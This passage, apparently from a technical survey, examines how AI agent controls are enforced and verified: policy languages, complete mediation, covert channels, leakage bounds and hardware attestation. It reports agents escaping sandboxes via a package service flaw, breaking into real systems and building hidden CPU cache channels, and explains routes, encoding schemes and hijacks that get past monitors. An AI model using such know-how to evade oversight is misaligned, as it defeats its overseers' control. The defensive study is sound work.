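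FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, uses rules written in Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases. A rule consists of a conclusion, the sign `:-` and the conditions for it. These three rules block an outgoing message that depends on untrusted input:

```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(x)    :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x).
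```

The middle rule refers to itself, so it can trace where data came from through a chain of dependencies of any length. Evaluation still always finishes because the set of recorded facts is finite. Analysis before deployment is weaker than it is for Cedar. Palumbo and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions and redundant rules, but note that these checks are not always complete for recursive policies.

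A person can write the rules, or a language model can translate them from prose. Palumbo and colleagues propose two reviews of a translation, one for coverage (each requirement in the prose has at least one rule) and one for faithfulness (each rule has a basis in the prose), but they say the translation carries no formal guarantee. They derive from the system's design that the monitor never releases an action the finished policy denies, given complete mediation and accurate facts. They offer no machine-checked proof of the code.

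In one test of FORGE, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent and a prompt that repeated the user's request, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs without enforcement and 0.9% with it. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy based on information-flow labels reduced the attack success rate to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. The choice between these two policies, both enforced by the same software, affected usefulness much more than security.

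For τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline's and the shop's prose rules into several dozen Datalog rules each. Averaged over three AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop's. Their appendix also shows where the rules differ from the prose:

- Both sets of prose rules tell the agent to make one tool call at a time, but the Datalog policies do not include this. With enforcement on, 34.0% of the airline turns that used tools still contained several calls, against 34.5% without it.
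- The airline policy requires the user's confirmation before any change to a reservation, but accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the relevant conversation. A "yes" to one booking can therefore count as consent to cancelling another.

The benchmark's scores would not reveal such gaps, because they mainly reflect whether the agent reached the right outcome. In 17 of the shop runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before checking who the user was, and 13 of those runs received full marks. A good score is evidence that a policy does not obstruct the work, but much weaker evidence that it contains everything the prose requires.

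### VeriGuard's proof and the language model around it

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, give the language model a larger part. From a request in plain English, the model writes a policy function in Python and a set of constraints that the function must satisfy. It also raises questions about ambiguities, which the user answers. If no user is available, another module picks the most plausible reading. The system then generates and runs tests, and finally passes the code to Nagini, a verifier for Python, which tries to prove

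{C_pre} p {C_post}

The proof must show that if the conditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, the conditions C_post hold when it finishes. For the law firm's original email rule, C_post might be "if p returns allow, every recipient is the outside lawyer". If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work.

The proof shows that the code satisfies the constraints, but the same language model can write both from the same request. If the model takes "our outside lawyer" to mean anyone at that lawyer's firm, the code and the constraints may contain the same mistake, and Nagini will accept them. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the soundness of the verification depends on the user checking the constraints. A verifier also accepts empty constraints, as Moon and Varshney's vacuous rule about documents illustrates.

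A language model is also used while the agent runs, to extract the verified function's arguments from the agent's inputs and outputs. In an example from the instructions that Miculicich and colleagues give their model, the text asks for an email to one written-out address and to a second person identified only by name. The expected output contains an address for both people, so the second one must be a guess. The verified function would then approve or refuse the guessed address, but the email tool might use a different one. AgentCore and FORGE can avoid this problem for ordinary arguments by taking them directly from the tool call.

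On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, VeriGuard reduced attack success to 0% with all four AI models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A simpler baseline, in which a language model judged compliance, also reached 0%, but agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, they completed 63.3% of tasks with VeriGuard and 40.2% with the baseline.

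Little of this is evidence for the value of the proof. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one by one, attack success apparently reached 0% before they added formal verification. Task completion also depended heavily on how the system responded to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 38.1% when the system only blocked the offending action, and the full 63.3% when the system halted the tool call and asked the agent for a new plan. A proof could still matter for inputs outside the benchmark, but these results cannot show how much.

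### "Disclose no identifying information"

Some requirements cannot be translated exactly into a formal policy, however careful the author is. Suppose the law firm must not disclose identifying information about a witness. "The surgeon who left the county hospital in March" contains no name, but it identifies one person to anybody who knows the hospital. Whether a text identifies someone depends on what its reader already knows, and a tool call has no field for that. The firm therefore has no exact formula to give a solver, and a critic could fairly object that formal policies omit the rules people care about most.

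One option is to use a proxy, a condition that software can test and that roughly tracks the requirement. AWS translates "reject any dispute filing whose description contains a Social Security number" into a call to a detection service. The rule rejects the filing if the service's confidence is at least 0.2, the default used because the original requirement gave no threshold. A proof could show that the rule compares the confidence with 0.2 correctly, but not that the service recognises every Social Security number.

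Palumbo and colleagues use a language model as a proxy in a personal assistant that answers questions from its owner's manager. The manager asks when the owner is free, and the assistant's first answer mentions doctor's appointments, a family dinner and stress about a client. A Datalog rule has a language model check whether the answer gives reasons for being unavailable, and blocks the answer because it does. The assistant then retries with only the rejected answer and the objection, without the underlying messages, and replies with just the times. This design limits what a retry can add, but any private detail that the checking model misses is leaked to the manager. Palumbo and colleagues leave the model's error rate under attack as an open question.

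Replacing the intended policy with a stricter rule can remove the need for judgement. The rule "No text derived from the witness's file leaves the firm" is exact if labels stay with the data as it is copied and reworked, but it also blocks a harmless note that the witness's statement has arrived.

Another answer is to require human approval. The same assistant may send project information to an outside client only if the record contains a vice-president's approval. This rule is deterministic, and the agent cannot satisfy it by rewording its answer. But the published rule does not tie the approval to a particular text, so an approval might cover more than the vice-president saw. AWS's rule for large refunds is stricter because it requires approval for the same charge. A firm could store a cryptographic hash of the approved email and permit only that email. The approver would still have to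 read it properly, and Anthropic's testers mostly failed to refuse a dangerous command placed among routine requests.

The firm can also have the agent answer the manager's question through a narrower tool, which returns only "free" or "busy" for each half-day of the working week instead of free text. The reply then has no field for a name or an illness, and a solver can check a rule over the remaining fields. An agent could still encode a secret in its choice of half-days, as with the agent that chose a meeting day. But ten half-days allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answers, so each reply carries at most ten bits. Narrow tools work well for calendars and payments, but the weekly case summary needs free text. A lawyer at the firm would have to read each summary before it goes out, or the firm would have to accept whatever its proxy misses.

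## Can any effect go round the control?

A monitor controls only the requests that reach it. The soundness theorem for agent frameworks assumed complete mediation, meaning that every effect passes through the monitor, and a proof can hardly do without this assumption. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) explains that if the agent can act without going through the monitor, the proof must either describe how that particular agent behaves or allow for every change that any agent could make. If those changes include breaking the rule during any call, no call can be authorised.

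*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) shows why complete mediation usually remains an assumption. The paper specifies a gate that acts only on an execution grant, a signed permission for one particular action. A reviewer can check whether the gate requires a valid grant by reading its code. But whether every path to the effect leads through such a gate depends on the organisation's whole installation, including administrator pages and spare passwords that the gate's designer has never seen. Anyone making a claim about a real deployment therefore has to state which effects the gate protects, which components can produce them, and which other paths the organisation has closed.

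### Checking a map of routes

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, turn complete mediation into a property of a graph. Each route in the graph starts where the agent can request an effect and ends at a sink, the component that makes the effect permanent, such as a mail server. The enforcement points form a cut if

for every listed route r, every path from r's start to r's sink contains an enforcement point

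A program can check this quickly. It deletes the enforcement points from the graph and looks for a sink that the agent can still reach. Suppose the law firm's map has two routes:

```
email tool ------> monitor ------> mail server ------> recipient
calendar tool -------------------> mail server ------> recipient
```

The calendar tool can reach the mail server without going through the monitor, so the monitor alone does not control every route. The firm could put the check directly in front of the mail server, where both routes meet.

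Zhu and Wang's example has 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, including graphical windows, command lines and scripts, with 60 routes in all. They corrupted the description in 24 ways, and their checker rejected all 24. But they explicitly assume that the map matches the deployed system exactly. If the firm left the calendar tool off the map, the checker would still report a perfect cut. Proving the assumption is harder than checking the map, because it would require a complete formal description of the running system to compare with the map, and nobody has one for an ordinary office network.

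*Governed MCP* (2026) presents an experimental operating system for agents. Its author first claimed that a gate mediated all 123 of the system's paths. A later program listed the paths from inside the running system and found 59, of which the gate mediated 43. Ten of the other 16 reached nothing that needed protection, but six could store or fetch data or pass messages without a check. The author withdrew the claim. Reporting this as 73% coverage would be misleading, because an agent looking for a way out needs only one of the six.

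A gate can also be on the right route but act too late. Khan tested six agent frameworks, five of which had a built-in approval gate meant to pause a run until a person has decided. In all five, the gate paused only its own branch of the work, so an effect in a parallel branch went ahead during the pause and a later rejection could not stop it. This happened in 215 of 1,200 live runs on unmodified frameworks. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not show.

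### The inventory

To draw the map, an assessor needs a list of everything the agent can use, with the worst thing each item could do.

| Item | What to record | A possible way round at the law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every effect of each tool, including minor ones | The calendar tool emails invitations |
| Credentials | Every key or password that the agent's processes can read, and what it permits | A stored mail password lets a script log in to the mail server directly |
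| Network routes | Every address the machine can connect to | An old internal mail server accepts messages from any machine in the office |
| Shared storage | Every folder, database or cache that other programs also read | Another program copies the drafts folder to a website for clients |
| Background processes | Programs that keep running or start later | A scheduled script sends a file after the session ends |
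| Permitted services | Everything each service can reach in its turn | A document converter downloads web pages that a document links to |

In this inventory, "the agent" has to mean more than the model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* includes every process that runs for the agent, such as the code that drives the model and any program that either of them starts. *ZeroGate* (2026) adds retries and direct calls to a service's programming library. A tool removed from the list the agent sees still belongs in the inventory because, as Zhu and Wang point out, a script may be able to call it. They also tie each approval to a single route, since the same request can have different default settings in a graphical interface and on the command line.

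The assessor should also record what blocks each unwanted route and how firmly. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion column by the head of the software company Coder, describes a public scale from 0 to 4 for this. A restriction that a program can ignore scores 1, one that the operating system's kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3, and a resource that doesn't exist inside the sandbox scores 4. The scale seems useful, but most of the scores for existing products are based on documentation rather than tests.

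Placing the monitor at a lower boundary shortens the inventory. If the monitor runs on the host, like that of Hempel and colleagues, the assessor doesn't have to list the tools inside the virtual machine, but still has to list the machine's devices, its shared folders and the services it can contact. Blocking every destination that isn't on an approved list also helps, because a forgotten route then usually breaks a feature instead of allowing an unchecked effect.

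Khan's own gate covers only part of such a list. The operating system kernel forces network traffic through the gate, but shared files, shared memory and messages between programs on the same machine need another control.

### Two failed assumptions from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents could use the network only to install software packages, through one internal service. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in this service and reached the internet. This broke the assumption that the service gave the agents no wider access than the sandbox did. In its technical report the following month, OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access had not been enough, because shared services can provide "transitive paths" out.

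Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test environments that had live internet access, although Anthropic and the outside partner that built them believed they were offline. In six of 141,006 runs, a model broke into the real systems of one of three organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* later put the number of incidents at four, all in environments from the same partner.

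An inventory of OpenAI's evaluation would have listed the package service but not what that service could reach. In Anthropic's case the entry for network routes was false, so the models didn't need to find a flaw in the isolation. A commentary in SC Media argues that a contract clause stating that an environment is isolated can't replace a dated record of the network policy in force during each run.

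### Lampson's confinement problem

Even if the firm closes every listed route, data can leave through channels that nobody designed as routes. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem. Leaks are harder to detect than wrong results because they generally leave no sign.

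Some of Lampson's examples are obvious, such as a message to the owner or a file in the owner's directory. Others are more subtle:

- The program writes the data to a temporary file and gives the owner access to it. The owner keeps checking for the file and reads it before the program finishes and the file is destroyed.
- It opens and closes a file that it may only read. Another program finds the file locked or free, and learns one bit each time.
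- It encodes data in the bill for its services.
- It varies how hard it works the computer, and another program reads the message from changes in the computer's performance.

Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, because its purpose is to carry information to the owner. He called the load on the computer a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information. Security engineers now usually count storage channels, such as the locked file, as covert too.

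Total isolation would stop all of this, but the program could then call no other program, not even the operating system. Lampson considered that impractical and proposed a weaker rule called transitivity, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined. OpenAI's package service did not meet this rule because it was neither trustworthy nor confined with the agents.

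Lampson proposed masking for the bill and the load on the computer, which means the customer decides what goes into each channel. For example, the customer could work out the bill from published prices, and the program could only accept or refuse the job.

The operating system still has to block every remaining channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. With a suitable code, a program can send a message through any effect it has on the computer, however small. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026), agents in separate virtual machines communicated through the hardware they shared, although most such channels were slow and the testers usually gave the agents guidance.

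### How much can leak through permitted choices

Lampson also suggested an easier approach for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting how much a channel can carry. If the channel consists of choices that the policy permits, simple arithmetic gives the limit.

Suppose the law firm's agent may propose one of eight meeting times to the other side. Somebody who shares a code with the agent, perhaps through instructions planted in a document, learns which of eight messages the agent picked. That is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With k options each time, m choices can form kᵐ different sequences. To convey an encryption key of 256 bits, the agent needs at least as many sequences as there are possible keys:

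kᵐ ≥ 2²⁵⁶, so m ≥ 256 / log₂ k

For k = 8 this gives m ≥ 85.3, so the agent needs 86 proposals, and each of them obeys the policy.

| What the agent chooses each time | Options (k) | Bits | Choices needed for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 256 |
| One of eight meeting times | 8 | 3 | 86 |
| Free or busy for each of ten half-days | 1,024 | 10 | 26 |
| One of eight meeting times, and the minute in an eight-hour day at which to send the proposal | 3,840 | 11.9 | 22 |

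The last row shows how easy it is to undercount the possible signals. The policy mentions only the eight meeting times, but the recipient also sees when each proposal arrives, and the agent can signal by sending nothing. Free text can carry much more. A 2,000-character summary drawn from a set of 64 characters could carry up to 12,000 bits, enough for 46 such keys, although a summary that has to read naturally would carry far less.

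To lower the bound, the firm can give the agent fewer options per choice or allow it fewer choices. At one proposal a week, 86 proposals take more than a year and a half. If the firm also replaces the key every month, the agent can convey at most 15 bits of any key before that key expires. Masking works here too. Ordinary software could send every proposal at five o'clock and pick the first time that is free in both calendars, so the agent could not encode anything in its choice of time. To guard against channels through shared hardware, the firm could run the agent on a machine that no outsider's program uses.

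Noise also lowers the bound, but less than one might expect. If an observer misreads a yes-or-no signal with probability p, Shannon's formula gives the capacity of each signal as

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.4 this is about 0.029 bits, so roughly 8,800 signals could still carry the key.

An assessor can therefore often defend a claim that the meeting proposals leak at most 3 bits a week, even where a claim that nothing leaks (noninterference, in formal terms) would be false or impossible to prove. The bound covers only identified channels, and it doesn't measure how much each bit matters. A limit of 3 bits a week protects a long key well, but a single proposal can reveal whether a client wants to settle or fight, because that takes only one bit.

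### What tests add

Testing can find an open route, and with enough trials it can also put a number on how often a control fails. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, and a claim of one in a million needs three million clean trials. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in its comparison with auto mode, which gives an upper bound of about 0.9% on its failure rate. That bound holds only if the 344 results were independent and future attacks resemble those tested.

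An adversary can choose inputs unlike those used in testing. Suppose a law firm's monitor has a bug that lets through any email whose subject line starts with one particular sequence of eight letters. There are 26⁸ such sequences, about 209 billion. Three million tests with random letters would have about one chance in 70,000 of hitting the bug, so the tester would almost certainly report a failure rate below one in a million. That rate would be correct for random subject lines. But an agent that discovered the sequence, perhaps by reading the monitor's code, could use it to get every email past the monitor.

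A skilled tester who looks for hard cases instead might well find the bug. But these attempts aren't a random sample, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply to them. A clean result shows only that these testers found nothing, which was Anderson's complaint about tiger teams.

Even without an adversary, a low failure rate may still be too high. At a rate of one failure per million actions, agents that take ten million actions a day would cause ten failures a day.

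Routine checks that the system denies forbidden actions are also worth doing because a single counterexample disproves the claim that an environment is offline. If a small program run inside the environment can open an outside connection, the claim is false.

Anthropic's figures suggest that testing connections from inside the environment is far more efficient than sampling what agents do. A random sample of 300 of its 141,006 runs would have had almost a 99% chance of missing all six affected runs. One connection attempt from inside a misconfigured environment would probably have revealed the open route before any agent used it. Anthropic wrote that validating all internet access paths before the evaluations would have helped to find the problem sooner.

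*ZeroGate* recommends two checks for a deployed gate. First, the operator calls the destination directly with the agent's own credentials, because a test account with fewer permissions could miss a route around the gate. Second, the operator stops the gate and verifies that no other worker can carry out the protected action. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work.

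Such checks can catch a rule that somebody switched off during a repair, a credential that has gained permissions, or an update that opened a new connection. A refused attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it shows only that one route was closed at one moment and shows nothing about routes missing from the inventory. The firm should repeat the checks after every change and add a new one whenever the inventory grows.

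### AgentGuard's probabilities

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes a more ambitious use of observed behaviour, estimating an agent's chances of success or failure while it works. The system logs each step as a move between states that a developer has defined, such as "collect information" or "try to fix the bug". It uses the frequencies of these moves to build a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent chooses an action and each possible next state follows with a certain probability. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, uses the model to calculate values such as the highest probability of reaching a successful fix or the expected number of cycles. If a value crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can alert a person or respond automatically.

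The proof of concept concerns an agent that repairs software. In Koohestani's illustration, after the agent forms a hypothesis about a bug, it searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. Numbers like these could help an operator stop an agent that keeps repeating the same steps, but they are much weaker evidence that an agent is contained.

Storm's calculation is only as accurate as the model's probabilities, which come from counts. If the 75% came from 40 observations, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 60% to 86%. A model built on raw frequencies would also give zero probability to any move the agent has never made, even if that move is possible. Suppose that 600 visits to "collect information" never led to contact with an outside address. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5% per visit, so a run with ten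 such visits could make contact almost 5% of the time.

The bound also assumes that the agent keeps behaving as before. Koohestani suggests learning methods that adjust when behaviour drifts, but an agent that reads a planted instruction can change its behaviour within one step, before the model has any data on the change. Koohestani accepts that runtime verification cannot prove properties of unobserved paths.

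The developer also has to define the states by hand, so the model has no state for an effect the developer didn't think of. At the law firm, the calendar tool would probably come under "arrange a meeting", and AgentGuard would record an invitation containing case text as an ordinary step.

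## Is the verified control the one that is running?

The law firm's server may still be running version 1 of the email monitor after reviewers have approved version 2, and a compromised server may misreport its own hashes.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation in which a monitor runs a purely local check just before the agent starts, comparing the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with approved values. This catches a swapped tool, but every comparison happens inside the same process. The paper distinguishes this check from full attestation, which would also measure the host and let a remote party inspect the result.

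### What each step of remote attestation prevents

Remote attestation leaves the signing to hardware that the server's software cannot alter. *RFC 9334*, from the internet standards body IETF, names the roles. An attester (here the firm's server) produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the attester. A client that wants to know which monitor handles its documents is the relying party, and its auditor could be the verifier.

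The hardware usually provides a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area whose memory the processor protects even from the operating system and the machine's owner. In a confidential virtual machine, the protection covers a whole virtual machine. A common design works as follows:

1. The hardware hashes the first program that loads, and each program then hashes the next one before starting it. Every hash goes into a running measurement, mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(componentᵢ)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. If anyone alters the monitor, the final value changes.
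2. The hardware holds the measurement where later software can add to it but cannot reset it. Otherwise version 1 could start and then replace the measurement with version 2's.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number. Without one, the server could save a valid report on Monday, load another monitor on Tuesday and send Monday's report again.
4. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce with a key that chains back to the manufacturer, so ordinary software cannot forge a report. The signed data should also include the hash of a public key created inside the TEE. Without it, a dishonest server could forward the nonce to an honest machine and pass off that machine's report as its own.
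5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the expected value. A genuine report about version 1 fails this comparison.

*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a pre-launch audit of a service that lets WhatsApp users have an AI summarise their messages inside TEEs, so that Meta cannot read them. One of the faults was a missing nonce. Without it, an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have kept its report and session keys and used them to impersonate the service indefinitely from any computer. Meta now includes a random number from the user's device in every report.

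### From reviewed source code to an expected hash

Reviews and proofs mostly concern source code, but the hardware hashes the files that a compiler made from it. The verifier therefore needs a reliable link between the two:

```
reviewed source --build--> program file --hash--> published value

|

compare

|
running machine --measure--> signed report ------------+
```

A reproducible build links a hash to its source code, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ because the compiler writes the date or a folder name into the file, so an outsider must trust the developer's claim that a hash belongs to the source. With a reproducible build, the client's auditor can compile the monitor and compute the expected hash independently. The compiler stays in the trusted base, though, because a compiler bug would appear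 in every copy.

Publishing the hash makes it harder for an operator to keep a special version for one customer. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes such a scheme. Meta submits the hash of each component to a log run by Cloudflare, which signs the entry. WhatsApp on the user's phone does not connect to a server without valid signatures for its components. Researchers can get the program files, but Trail of Bits found that making the images fully reproducible was still difficult.

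Meta's scheme keeps its AI models and system prompts private. The same secrecy would be a limitation for a model-based monitor because outsiders could not read what its instructions allow. A matching hash would show only that the operator had not changed those instructions since approving them.

### A matching hash and an unmeasured policy file

Suppose the client's auditor has checked the source of version 2, built it and computed the expected hashes. The monitor reads the permitted recipients from a separate policy file when it starts. An administrator adds a stranger's address to that file and restarts the server. The hashes below are shortened.

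| Component | In the measurement? | Expected | On the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | yes | a41c | a41c |
| Operating system kernel | yes | 7be0 | 7be0 |
| Monitor, version 2 | yes | 93d5 | 93d5 |
| Policy file | no | the lawyer's address | the lawyer's address and a stranger's |

The signed report is valid, the measurement matches, and any proof that version 2 follows its policy still holds, but the agent can now write to the stranger.

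To close the gap, the firm can extend the measurement with the policy, m′ = H(m ‖ H(policy file)), so that the extra address changes the final value. It should do the same for every setting that affects the result, such as a switch that makes the monitor record its decisions without enforcing them. The drawback is that somebody has to approve and publish a new expected value after each legitimate change.

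Trail of Bits found the same kind of gap in WhatsApp's system, which loaded configuration files after the measurement. An insider could have used a setting in those files to make the server run additional code, and the attestation would still have been valid. The measurement also left out the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. A malicious host could have supplied false tables to read protected memory.

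Meta added a bootloader that verifies the hardware tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement. It also restricted which characters the settings may contain and added a check for names known to be dangerous. The settings repair seems weaker, because whoever writes the check has to anticipate every dangerous setting. The audit found 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and it chose to leave the other eight, which were minor.

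Sometimes a developer wants to keep a component out of the measurement. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can keep an agent private and still prove that a particular public guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs, ran on a response. The measurement m covers the guardrail, which loads into a TEE first, but not the private agent, which loads afterwards. For an input x and response r, the hardware signs m together with Hash(x, r).

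In tests, verification detected all 10 attempts with a modified guardrail, as well as 100 altered reports and 100 altered responses. Responses and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE, and the machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one that could run the agent.

The unmeasured agent is a risk in this design because it may be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code. Their content-safety guardrail also called a language model through an outside service, so the attestation covered the code that called the model but not the machine that ran it. The model caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and a dishonest developer could practise evading it because it is public. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof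 of safety.

### Omega's attested policy monitor

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, put the agents, the policy monitor and the language model inside one attested system. Omega, as they call it, is for agents on rented servers whose operator may be hostile. It runs many agents in a single confidential virtual machine and the language model on a confidential GPU, an AI processor with similar protection. The design divides the virtual machine into three privilege levels:

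- A small program at the highest level measures what loads after it and controls which memory the other levels can use.
- The middle level contains the storage and network code and the orchestrator, which starts the agents and enforces the policy.
- The agents and the language model run at the lowest level.

Agents have no network access of their own. A tool call or a message to another agent must go through the orchestrator, which checks the destination, function and arguments, and can limit how often the agent calls a function. Because the monitor is outside the agent's memory, the agent cannot switch it off or edit its rules.

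The user checks a report on the platform and the GPU before sending anything confidential, then submits the task with a policy and a new nonce. Omega returns the result with a second report, which covers the input, the user's policy, the agent's built-in policy, the model and the result. At the law firm, such a report would have revealed the stranger's address, because the changed policy would have had a different hash. Omega also returns the relevant part of a tamper-evident log of the agent's actions and the monitor's decisions.

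Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that verifies security protocols, to prove that if a user accepts the second report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof holds even if an attacker can read, change or drop any network message, but it assumes that the hardware's attestation works. It covers the protocol but not the orchestrator, a Python program that remains in the trusted base.

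| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Attest the platform | 8.3 s |
| Attest the language model | 15.6 s |
| Attest the agent | 1.6 s |
| Attest one input and its output | about 0.2 s |
| Check one tool call against the policy | about 0.04 s |
| One request to the language model, for comparison | about 1.67 s |

Omega can reuse the slowest measurements, so users don't have to wait 25 seconds for each task. Excluding measurement time, each turn on web tasks took an average of 36% longer than with ordinary containers and 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines. Omega was still 5% to 20% faster than giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine.

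However, the prototype did not include the isolation between privilege levels, and Bodea and colleagues evaluated it without the measured start-up. They estimate from a separate measurement that the isolation would add at most 0.03% to the running time. That may well be right, but nobody has yet tested the complete design.

Bodea and colleagues also tested five kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without a policy and never succeeded with one, although stopping one kind required the user to confirm each sensitive action. They had written both the attacks and a matching policy for each, so the result shows that the monitor enforces a suitable policy but is little evidence of how it handles attacks that the policy's author did not expect. The strongest model tested made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts without an attack, 71% under attack, and 81% under attack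 with the policy on.

### Attesting the facts behind an action

Even a fully attested agent can act on a false belief. It may release a new version of a program that failed its tests, and inspecting the agent's code or the tool call would not reveal the failure. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, June 2026) therefore proposes requiring attestation of the facts that justify an action. The proposal is modelled on how institutions treat doctors. A pharmacy requires a valid licence for a controlled-drug prescription but does not examine the doctor's reasoning.

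The agent has no authority to carry out certain high-risk actions itself. Instead:

1. It declares the action to a central hub, which issues a random identifier and lists the facts required.
2. It collects each fact from an independent service. The service signs the fact together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks that every required statement is present, correctly signed, unexpired and made for this identifier. It then evaluates a Cedar policy over the facts.
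4. If the policy permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so.

In one example, an agent tries to deploy new software. The policy requires passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewer approvals, no unresolved review comments, and no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. Three separate services supply these facts in signed statements. The agent delivers the statements but cannot forge them, because it does not have the services' signing keys.

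The published example appears to need one more safeguard, the build's hash in each statement. The testing service's statement gives the test result and the coverage, but not which build it tested. If the identifier stands only for "deploy to production", the agent could have one build tested and then deploy another, which the hash would prevent.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. A signature shows that a service made a statement but not that the statement is true, and the facts can change before the statement expires. At the law firm, the case register might sign a statement, valid for five minutes, that the outside lawyer still represents the client. If the client dismisses the lawyer in the fourth minute, the agent can still send the email. An agent could also reach a harmful goal through several steps that each satisfy the policy.

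*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, which attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a supercomputer obey constraints derived from its authorised job. This is closer to what a relying party wants to know. But the signature then covers a judgement about behaviour, so its value depends on how completely AEGIS observes the agent and how well the constraints describe the job.

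### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation identifies the software that a machine loaded, whether or not that software has bugs. If version 2 has a bug that makes it check only the first address on each email, the hardware will still sign version 2's measurement.

A measurement taken at loading does not change if an attacker later takes over the running monitor. Similarly, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that after a prompt injection, a trusted execution environment keeps running the hijacked agent and every cryptographic check still passes. Regular restarts can limit how long a takeover lasts, and Meta reboots all its confidential virtual machines for freshness. Meta also publishes an updated list of withdrawn software every three hours, which helps once somebody has discovered a flaw.

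A valid attestation report also cannot show that no other machine is doing the same work. The law firm's attested server may be working correctly while an old test server sends email with the same password. Otsuka and colleagues note that operators can replicate TEEs across machines, so attesting one does not show that it is the only one.

The firm can prevent an unattested machine from logging in to the mail server by keeping the password from it. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a service that releases secrets, such as decryption keys, only to software that has passed attestation. If the mail password existed only in such a service and in the attested monitor, the test server could not log in. But the firm would again have to show complete mediation, by establishing that nobody had kept another copy of the password and that the mail server accepted no other login.

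All of this depends on the security of the hardware. Anyone who extracts the signing key from one genuine chip can sign any measurement, and a verifier that accepts every chip of that type will accept it. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that WhatsApp's system had this flaw because it did not tie attestation to processors under Meta's control. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log, so a chip compromised elsewhere should no longer be enough to pass attestation.

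Researchers have published several kinds of attack on TEEs, and the manufacturers' responses differ:

- **Firmware flaws.** Researchers have extracted keys from AMD processors with older firmware. AMD issues patches and certifies each processor's patch level, so clients can refuse outdated machines. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp had relied on the level the firmware itself reported, which compromised firmware could misstate. Meta's client now checks AMD's certificate.
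- **Side channels.** These attacks infer secrets from indirect signs, such as a program's use of shared hardware. According to Meta, AMD treats some of them as outside what its protection is meant to stop, which leaves the defence to whoever writes the software.
- **Physical attacks.** Researchers have published attacks on both AMD's and Intel's TEEs by people with access to the machine. AMD's design does not fully cover advanced attacks of this type.
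- **Unencrypted GPU data.** The Nvidia GPUs in Meta's system do not encrypt their own memory or the links between GPUs. Meta relies partly on the difficulty of tapping them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation can encrypt the links.

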